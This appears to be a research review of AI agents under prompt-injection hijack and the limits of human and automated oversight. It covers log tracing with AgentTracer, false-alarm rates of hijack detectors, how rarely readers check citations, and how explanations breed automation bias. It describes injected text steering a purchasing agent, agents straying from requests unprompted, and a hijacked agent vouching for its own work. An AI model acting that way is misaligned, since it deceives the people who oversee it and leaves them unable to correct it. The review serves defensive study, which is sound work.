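1. It finds the user's request that led up to the call, and sets aside the rest of the log.
2. It uses the agent's reasoning records to work out which earlier result led to which later tool call.
3. It compares each call with what the request authorized, looking at the kind of action, its target and conditions such as amounts.
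4. It follows the chain of unauthorized calls back to its start. If the chain starts with material from outside, such as a web page, it reports that material as the source of the injection.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks from two benchmarks, mixed into five months of logs with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It identified the line where the malicious text entered in 94.17% of cases and recovered about 90% of the malicious tool calls. In a separate test on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the point of entry in 94% of cases, while the general-purpose agents Codex and OpenClaw, reading the raw logs, found it in 70% and 69%. The two general-purpose agents recovered fewer than half of the malicious calls, so a manager who relied on them would often have found the catalogue but missed some of what the agent did afterwards.

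Much of AgentTracer's success depends on the reasoning records. When Yao and colleagues linked tool calls by their order in time instead, AgentTracer found 74% of entry points rather than 91%, and recovered 59% of malicious calls rather than 90%. But overseers often get no reasoning records, as with Anthropic's newer models. When available, the records can be useful despite their omissions, because AgentTracer uses them only to connect actions that appear in the log.

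The 94% applies only after someone has found a suspicious tool call to trace, so it is not a detection rate. The system also does not cover attacks that cause no tool call. If the hidden text in the catalogue had changed only the recommendation, the one action to investigate would be the valve order, which the manager approved herself.

An agent can take an unauthorized step without having been attacked. In 100 logs without any injection, Yao and colleagues examined 394 steps and found 25 in which the agent had strayed from the user's request on its own. AgentTracer wrongly flagged another 13 legitimate steps. It classifies an incident as an injection only if the chain leads back to outside material, which should prevent many false reports of an attack.

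### Alerts when hijacks are rare

A company with thousands of agent sessions a week can't have someone read every log, so it may use a detector to choose which ones to review. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the evaluations that mixed normal sessions with attacks or other anomalies, 16% to 86% of the test cases were anomalous. Successful hijacks are probably much rarer in practice.

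The share of alerts that are real, called precision, depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of sessions that are hijacked:

precision = (share hijacked × detection rate) ÷ (share hijacked × detection rate + share not hijacked × false alarm rate)

Take 1,000 sessions, of which 20 (2%) are hijacked. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested combines a count of the tools an agent used with general features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. It flags 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of the others:

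- 20 × 0.771 ≈ 15 true alerts
- 980 × 0.192 ≈ 188 false alerts

The security team receives 203 alerts, of which about one in 13 is real, and five hijacked sessions go through without an alert. The same calculation for other detectors on the same benchmark gives these results, with rounded counts:

| Detector | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Hijacks caught (of 20) | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
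| Combined (tools and behaviour) | 203 | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| Sequence model (order of tool calls) | 58 | 14 | 44 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 3.3 70B | 233 | 17 | 217 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 324 | 17 | 307 | 5.4% |

Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, its precision at the same 2% rate was 9.6% with Llama and roughly 32% with Claude (margin of error 20% to 59%).

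These detectors are all reasonably good at telling hijacked sessions from sound ones. The combined detector has a d′ of about 1.6 and the sequence model about 2.2, both well above the 0.84 for the imaginary manager without citations. Most of their alerts are still false because there are 49 sound sessions for every hijacked one. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, the combined detector's precision would fall to 0.4%, or one real alert in 250.

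Precision also depends on the company's ordinary work. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of routine sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% in a company whose harmless sessions were all routine and 3.9% in one where they all resembled attacks. A purchasing agent that emails outside firms all day may be closer to the second case.

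A detector that does well in its developer's tests may also fail on another company's agents. One detector that read the full text of the logs made no false alarms on the first benchmark, apparently because it had learned quirks of the model-generated test data. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on that benchmark, including this one, did better than chance on AgentDojo. But AlignmentCheck, which they did not train on either benchmark, ranked AgentDojo sessions well, although Meta may have had AgentDojo in mind when it wrote the prompt.

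Even a detector with low precision can save a lot of work. If each log takes ten minutes to examine, the combined detector's 203 alerts take about 34 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000 sessions. The team finds 15 of the 20 hijacks if it recognizes every one it examines. But an analyst may examine logs less carefully after a dozen false alarms in a row.

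## Whether readers check citations, and what citations do to their judgement

The purchasing manager has to open the link to discover that the 97% in the survey is supplier A's, or that someone at supplier B owns the magazine. Most people who read AI answers don't open the links.

### How often people look

Browsing logs are the best evidence of everyday behaviour. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing of 900 US adults who let an app track them in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits, even though 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

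Pew Research Center may have missed a few clicks, because it recorded no more than three links from each summary and only collected the summaries when it re-ran the searches in April, by which time some had probably changed. The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries discourage clicking, because Google shows them more often for questions and long searches, which may attract fewer clicks anyway. Most everyday searches also have little at stake, whereas the manager is about to spend her company's money.

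People check more when a researcher asks them to judge the answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer. Of these people, 197 saw citations as small numbers, and hovering over a number with the mouse displayed the web address. Ding and colleagues counted hovering as checking. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people checked at least once. Presumably even fewer read a cited page, since that takes more effort than looking at an address.

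In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over and clicked on references most often in ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. Twelve students are too few to establish exact rates, but they checked few references even though their task was to judge accuracy. Their satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5.

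Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people not to search the web, so they could check the AI's answers only through its links. Participants opened at least one link in 26% of the answers that had them, and 189 people never opened any. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud on a video call with the researchers, and the rate was 64%, probably because being watched made them more careful.

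A reader who ignores the links may still check the answer some other way. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use any website while they answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Ordinary websites were consulted by 82 participants for all six questions and by 63 for none. The chatbot's links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages visited, so participants who checked nearly always looked for their own evidence instead of following its citations. They may have checked more than they would at home, because a web search button was next to the chatbot and they knew they were being tracked.

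All four online experiments in this section used paid volunteers, who typically spent 14 to 20 minutes on the task. A professional buyer has more to lose from a bad answer and knows more about valves. She may also read ten such reports a day for a year, and the experiments were too short to show how that would affect her vigilance.

### Which answers people check

People don't seem to focus their checking on the answers most likely to be wrong, which makes the low rate of checking matter more. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the AI gave an answer with links and no explanation, participants opened a link for 28.2% of the correct answers and 27.9% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, the rates were 25.0% and 22.1%.

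Yazan and colleagues also found that participants were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person, and people who generally trusted chatbots checked less. Participants visited websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. But they were also more likely to reject the answer in those cases, whether it was correct or wrong, so their suspicion did little to help them tell the two apart.

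Readers may also be more likely to check a citation when they see more of them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. Accidental hovering could explain some of the difference, because a mouse is more likely to cross five citation numbers than one.

If the manager checked links in 26% of reports, and was equally likely to check sound and corrupted ones, she would leave about three quarters of the corrupted reports unchecked. She would approve those unless something else in them made her reject them.

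### Citations and trust

Ding and colleagues took each answer from ChatGPT, cut it to three sentences if necessary and then searched Google for pages that matched it. The relevant citations were therefore all attached after the fact, as in post-rationalization. Other participants saw random citations, which came from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10:

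| Citations | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did, since the difference between 8.10 and 8.17 could be due to chance. These averages combine relevant and random citations. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that people trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than those with relevant ones. People therefore still trusted answers with random citations about 0.13 points more than answers with none.

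The evidence that random citations raise trust is weaker than Ding and colleagues suggest. The two estimates behind the 0.13 each have a standard error of about 0.09, so the true effect could easily be zero. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

Relevant and random citations looked identical until someone hovered over them, so the gap between the two is hard to explain as a reaction to quality. Participants who checked a random citation rated the answer 7.55 on average, roughly half a point below the average for relevant citations. If participants checked one answer in ten, this would lower the overall average by only about 0.06. Chance differences between the groups may explain much of the remaining gap.

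Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment and published their analysis plan before collecting the data. In spring 2024, 4,927 US adults read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the answers with their original links and another saw them without. The links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. When Li and Aral randomly shuffled participants among the groups in the data, a difference in trust this large came up only 3% of the time. The effect on trust is probably real, but it is only 1.5% of the scale's length, compared with about 4% for relevant citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

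For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral also prepared a version with one bad link, which was broken in five of the answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Neither kind of bad link measurably lowered trust. The result for broken links is fairly precise and rules out a drop of much more than 0.05 points. The result for irrelevant links has a margin of error of 0.13 points, more than the whole benefit of having links, so it doesn't show whether readers noticed them. Participants spent the longest on the first question they saw, but a bad link there made no detectable difference either.

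Li and Aral changed only one link per answer in this experiment. They showed that readers overlook a broken link, which suggests that a manager may not notice an invented survey without clicking on it. They did not test answers in which every link was bad, so *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) overstates the result when it summarizes the experiment as evidence that links and citations raise trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated.

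*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) audited answers about the news and found that chatbots that cited sources more often did not tend to be more accurate. If they had, readers might have had good reason to trust cited answers more. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but ranked third for accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth, at 85.0%.

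### Doubt can cause checking

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment who checked citations gave lower trust ratings, which the paper's abstract describes as a decrease in trust when people checked. The lower trust may have come before the checking, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to look at its sources. Ding and colleagues' theory predicts this, because it treats trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. Their statistical model also uses trust to predict checking, and such a model can't show which came first. Men, liberals and people in cities checked more often, and checkers may also have differed from other participants in ways that nobody measured.

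If checking lowered trust, participants who found an irrelevant link under one answer should have trusted the next few answers less. Ding and colleagues looked for this drop and didn't find it. A proper test would be to tell a random half of the participants to open the links, then compare trust between the two halves.

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who opened a link rated the AI's justification lower than those who didn't, by 0.25 points out of 7 when the AI was right and by 0.79 when it was wrong. Participants opened links about equally often in both cases, so doubts they had before clicking probably don't explain the larger gap for wrong answers. Some had apparently found a problem on the linked page.

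### Citations and correct answers

In a preregistered experiment, Kim and colleagues measured whether links helped people answer questions correctly. They chose 12 questions with two possible answers that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). Each participant answered eight of them with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, whose responses the researchers had written in advance. Four responses were correct and four were wrong. In each set of four, one response gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added three links, and one added both.

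Every question had two possible answers, so a participant who rejected a wrong response got the question right. The first column below is therefore also participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong, and d′ follows from the first two columns:

| Added to the AI's answer | Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | Correct answers rejected (false alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
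| Explanation only | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Links only | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

Links alone made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the correct ones, so they weren't just rejecting answers more readily. An explanation alone mainly led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, and *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also associates AI explanations with poorer detection of errors. The scores were negative largely because the wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

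Even in the best condition, participants accepted 68% of the wrong answers, although their sources were unusually good. Kim and colleagues collected the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that every page was real and relevant and that the pages were mostly accurate. Earlier audits show that agents' citations are often worse.

Most participants who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer. They opened a link for 25 of every 100 wrong answers that had links. Those who clicked rejected the wrong answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, but participants chose whether to click, and the clickers might have done better anyway. Clickers spent about two minutes on a question, one minute more than the others, which is not long to find a fact on an unfamiliar page.

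Opening links may not account for the whole benefit. Participants rejected 27% of wrong answers with links and 19.5% without. If links had helped only the people who opened them, those people would have had to reject just 5% of wrong answers without links, far fewer than everyone else. Part of this could be chance. The links may also have prompted some people to think for longer, since participants spent 83 seconds on a wrong answer with links only and 53 seconds on one with nothing added.

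Contradictions within an explanation also helped. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were right 30.3% of the time with these explanations and 16.7% of the time with the other wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it fits the idea that people catch an error when it conflicts with something they can see.

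The best format depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment it was right half the time, so links alone produced the most correct answers overall. If the rejection rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get 74% of questions right with an explanation and links, and 69% with links alone. However, they would catch 23% of the AI's wrong answers with the explanation, compared with 32% without it.

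### Feeling surer and judging better

Links can raise trust and improve answers at the same time, so these results need not conflict with Ding and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in their final answers. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Fewer people accepted the wrong answer when they were given links, but most still got the question wrong.

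Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral scored participants' judgements as right or wrong, so the rise in trust could have been a mistake or a reasonable response to a good answer.

The citations also gave readers different things to work with. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment could hover over a number to see an address, which might reveal that a page was about the wrong subject. Kim and colleagues' participants could open pages containing facts that contradicted the AI. For the manager, the usefulness of each kind of check depends on what is wrong with the source:

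| What the citation leads to | What the address suggests | What the page shows |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated page | Often, that something is wrong | Nothing about B's deliveries |
| A genuine survey that gives the 97% to supplier A | Nothing wrong | A contradiction of the agent's claim |
| A survey planted by someone working for B | Nothing wrong | Agreement with the agent's claim |

### What carries over to a planted source

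The improvement in accuracy that Kim and colleagues found relied on pages that could contradict the AI. A planted survey would give a manager who opened it more reason to approve the order, so most of that improvement should disappear. The effect on trust should carry over to planted sources, because it doesn't depend on the page being honest or even on the reader opening it. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

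Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to this situation. For the chatbot's wrong answers, they picked the misleading answer that came up most often in search results, so participants who searched the web would often find pages that agreed with the chatbot. For example, when participants were asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right, the chatbot sometimes gave 2000 instead of the correct answer, 2009. Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The pages were not planted and participants chose whether to search, so the result only suggests that checking helps little when the available pages repeat the error.

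Checking can make people more likely to believe something false. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online about a false or misleading news story made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true.

A second AI system may not help much either. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, consulting another AI made no statistically significant difference. If the manager asked a second agent about B's deliveries, that agent might well find the same planted survey.

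## Explanations, reasoning traces and automation bias

Even if the purchasing manager never opens a link, she will probably read the agent's explanation of why it chose supplier B, because it is in the report and takes only a minute to read. The explanation could protect her from a bad recommendation by helping her notice it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine's advice and neglecting other evidence. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, even though every other instrument gave a normal reading. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later documented it among doctors using software that advises them, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

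Automation bias is narrower than overreliance, which covers any acceptance of a wrong output. If a manager approves a bad order because she has only the agent's word to go on, she is overrelying on the agent, but this isn't automation bias because she has no other evidence to neglect. Telling her to be more careful, which might cure automation bias, wouldn't give her the evidence she lacks.

The risk also depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) summarize research going back to the 1990s, which found that automating the search for information often improves people's performance. Automating the decision makes people less able to notice and recover from errors, because they become complacent and lose track of the details. An agent that finds suppliers and then recommends one automates both the search and the decision.

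### The hope that explanations would help

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that most earlier experiments did not find that explanations reduce overreliance. The hope had been that people who saw bad reasoning would become suspicious of the conclusion.

In one of the best-known of these experiments, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of texts and answer logical reasoning questions with an AI's help. When the AI explained its answers, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. But Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) point out that they also did better when the AI gave only its recommendation and a confidence score. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, this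 was true even of explanations written by humans.

In 2023, *JAMA* published an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on clinicians who used biased diagnostic models. Explanations of the models' output brought no statistically significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI. Explanations also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and highlighting the image regions behind the prediction raised it only to 88.5%, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

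Most explanations in this older research showed which words, numbers or parts of an image had influenced the AI. Language models can instead write out an argument, which gives readers more to examine but can also be more persuasive.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments are a good test of automation bias because doctors know their subject and can draw on evidence apart from the AI. In the 2025 randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Everyone could ignore the advice and use conventional sources.

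Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained an error (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so those who read the wrong advice probably did even worse.

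The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the harm that bad advice did and how much from the help that good advice gave the control group. It also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

People may be especially vulnerable to bad advice after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A manager whose agent has chosen well for a year is in a similar position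 when it first makes a corrupted recommendation.

Neither experiment compared different kinds of explanation, but Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did so in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges below cover cases with sound and faulty explanations:

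| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it (last column), which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. They did better mainly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and because they were more willing to follow it when it was right. The advantage over a bare diagnosis remained after statistical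 adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but it was not significant in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

The list of five did much more damage. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people who see a set of named options stop thinking of others. An agent's shortlist of suppliers A, B and C might likewise keep the manager from asking about D.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations despite reporting less trust in them. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. The dermatologists may have been more confident in their own judgment because they assess images every day.

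Seeing the results may not correct the bias either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although they could see that the patients' recovery rates were no different. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the treatment did not work for anyone.

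One possible safeguard is for overseers to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong among doctors when the AI's explanation came first. Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which similar measures, such as delaying the explanation, led people to accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer correct ones.

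### Source passages compared with an AI's explanation

Irons and colleagues directly compared explanations with source text. They recruited 162 people in the United States to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. For each article, participants judged five answers, such as the location of the study and its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had prompted the same model to produce plausible errors, such as changing a study's location from Scotland to Alberta.

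Each participant had one of three aids:

- the full article as a PDF
- the three paragraphs of the article whose wording best matched the answer
- an explanation of the answer by a language model, without access to the article

The paper reports how often each group accepted answers and how often its judgements were correct. The share of errors caught follows from those two averages. Let *h* be the share of correct answers that participants accepted and *d* the share of wrong answers that they rejected:

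accuracy = 0.7*h* + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives:

*d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the group with explanations, *d* is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%. The last three columns of this table are calculated in the same way and are approximate:

| Aid | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
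|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% | 1.8 |

The paper's own tests on the wrong answers agree with the main result of this calculation. Participants given explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either other group, and both differences were large.

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the gaps could be due to chance. Yet people with explanations missed about 60% of the errors, compared with about 20% for people with passages. The d′ values were also close, so the explanations did little to change how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but they made people much readier to accept both. Participants seemed unaware of this effect, since all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

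The aids also differed in speed. Participants took an average of 46 seconds to reach a correct judgement with the full article, 33 with the passages and 25 with the explanation. At those speeds, checking 100 answers of which 30 are wrong would give roughly these results:

| Aid | Time | Errors caught (of 30) | Sound answers rejected (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 76 minutes | 22 | 6 |
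| Three passages | 55 minutes | 24 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 42 minutes | 12 | 1 |

The explanations saved 13 minutes compared with the passages but led to 12 more missed errors. For an overseer worried about corrupted decisions, the time saved does not justify the additional missed errors.

Irons and colleagues excluded the results for any article on which a participant had hardly used the aid, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The low detection rate with explanations therefore can't be explained by participants ignoring them.

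The instructions may have made the explanations more persuasive than they should have been. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and some participants may have caught errors only when it did. Someone who believes an independent checker has approved an answer has a decent reason to accept it, especially if they don't have the article. The manager could be misled in the same way by a "Verification" section in her agent's report that the agent wrote about its own work.

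Participants who saw explanations rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the article and 4.3 for those with passages. The explanations apparently made that AI look more reliable, even though all three groups trusted their aids about equally.

The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as the location of a study. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. Accuracy was also somewhat lower with the passages than with the full article, perhaps because three paragraphs don't contain everything needed to check a summary, but that gap could be due to chance. A recommendation that weighs price, safety and delivery is closer to a summary than to a single fact.

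The participants were members of the public who spent about 17 minutes on the task. Professionals might be harder to persuade, but the pattern matches older research on automation. Retrieving the passages automates the search for information, while an explanation that argues for an answer comes close to automating the decision.

### Reasoning traces and arguments for and against

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested reasoning traces, which Irons and colleagues did not. Participants saw mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. They were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for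 every correct judgement.

There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and another saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace as well. A third saw a summary of the trace, which resembles what most commercial systems show. For the remaining two groups, a different model wrote an explanation after the fact. In one group it argued only that the answer was right (one-sided), and in the other it gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong (two-sided). The d′ values below are calculated from the paper's rates:

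| Added to the answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 46% | 40% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 46% | 25% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 49% | 34% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 42% | 26% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 53% | 32% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

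The rejection rates for wrong answers come from one of the paper's tables. Another table implies slightly different rates, such as 47% with nothing added and 45% with the full trace.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their data support this only weakly. People who saw the full trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw both sides. The trace group also rejected wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, and accepted many more of the correct ones, so the trace may well have been informative.

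The differences in catching errors are also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 46% with nothing added and 53% with two-sided explanations is about seven answers. The margin of error on that gap is about 14 percentage points either way. Even the widest gap, between one-sided and two-sided explanations, could be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests.

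"False trust" in the last column is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust, but it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute that group's result to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. This is plausible, but it undercuts the claim that explanations increased false trust. The clearest sign of harm is that people shown one-sided explanations accepted 58% of the wrong answers, while people shown the answer alone accepted 54%, a difference of only about four answers.

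After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful but only 56.5% of the full traces, although the one-sided explanations came from a model that had no part in producing the answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Traces that people found unhelpful accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones, so a confusing trace was a useful warning. A summary that turns a confused trace into clear prose might remove that warning.

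Two-sided explanations remain a reasonable idea, and they are easy to produce. Irons and colleagues also mention earlier research on checking claims in which arguments for and against showed promise but did not eliminate overreliance. However, a model can always write a case against an answer, even a correct one. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make but the AI had not, such as dropping a minus sign or forgetting to halve the result. A manager who asked for the case against supplier B might similarly read that surveys can be out of date and that prices can change, which is true of every supplier.

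If an outsider has hijacked the agent, the overseer can't rely on it to write an honest case against its own recommendation. She would need to ask a separate system that had not read the reseller's catalogue.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which would explain why explanations help in some experiments and fail in so many others. In their main example, an AI says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it says only "yes", a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If it also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

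Many explanations don't let an overseer check an AI's answer without doing the task herself. An AI that judges film reviews can highlight the phrases that made it call a review positive, but those phrases may all come from the opening, before the critic turns against the film. The overseer still has to read the review to find out whether the AI is right.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. They then checked for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. All five results with verifiable explanations showed it. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it with just the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the outcomes were already known, so the split may be neater than a blind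 classification would have produced.

Vasconcelos and colleagues developed a similar idea into a theory and tested it in five studies with 731 participants. In their theory, a person chooses whether to accept the AI's answer, check it or do the whole task alone by weighing the effort of each option against what she stands to gain. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, she has little reason to check, and the explanation won't reduce overreliance. The researchers think this was true of many earlier experiments. For instance, judging whether an AI has counted the calories in a meal correctly takes about as long as estimating them yourself.

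In one set of maze studies, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard but not when it was easy. Overreliance was also lower when explanations took less effort to check and when people were paid more for correct answers. Automation bias in medicine seems to follow a similar pattern. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

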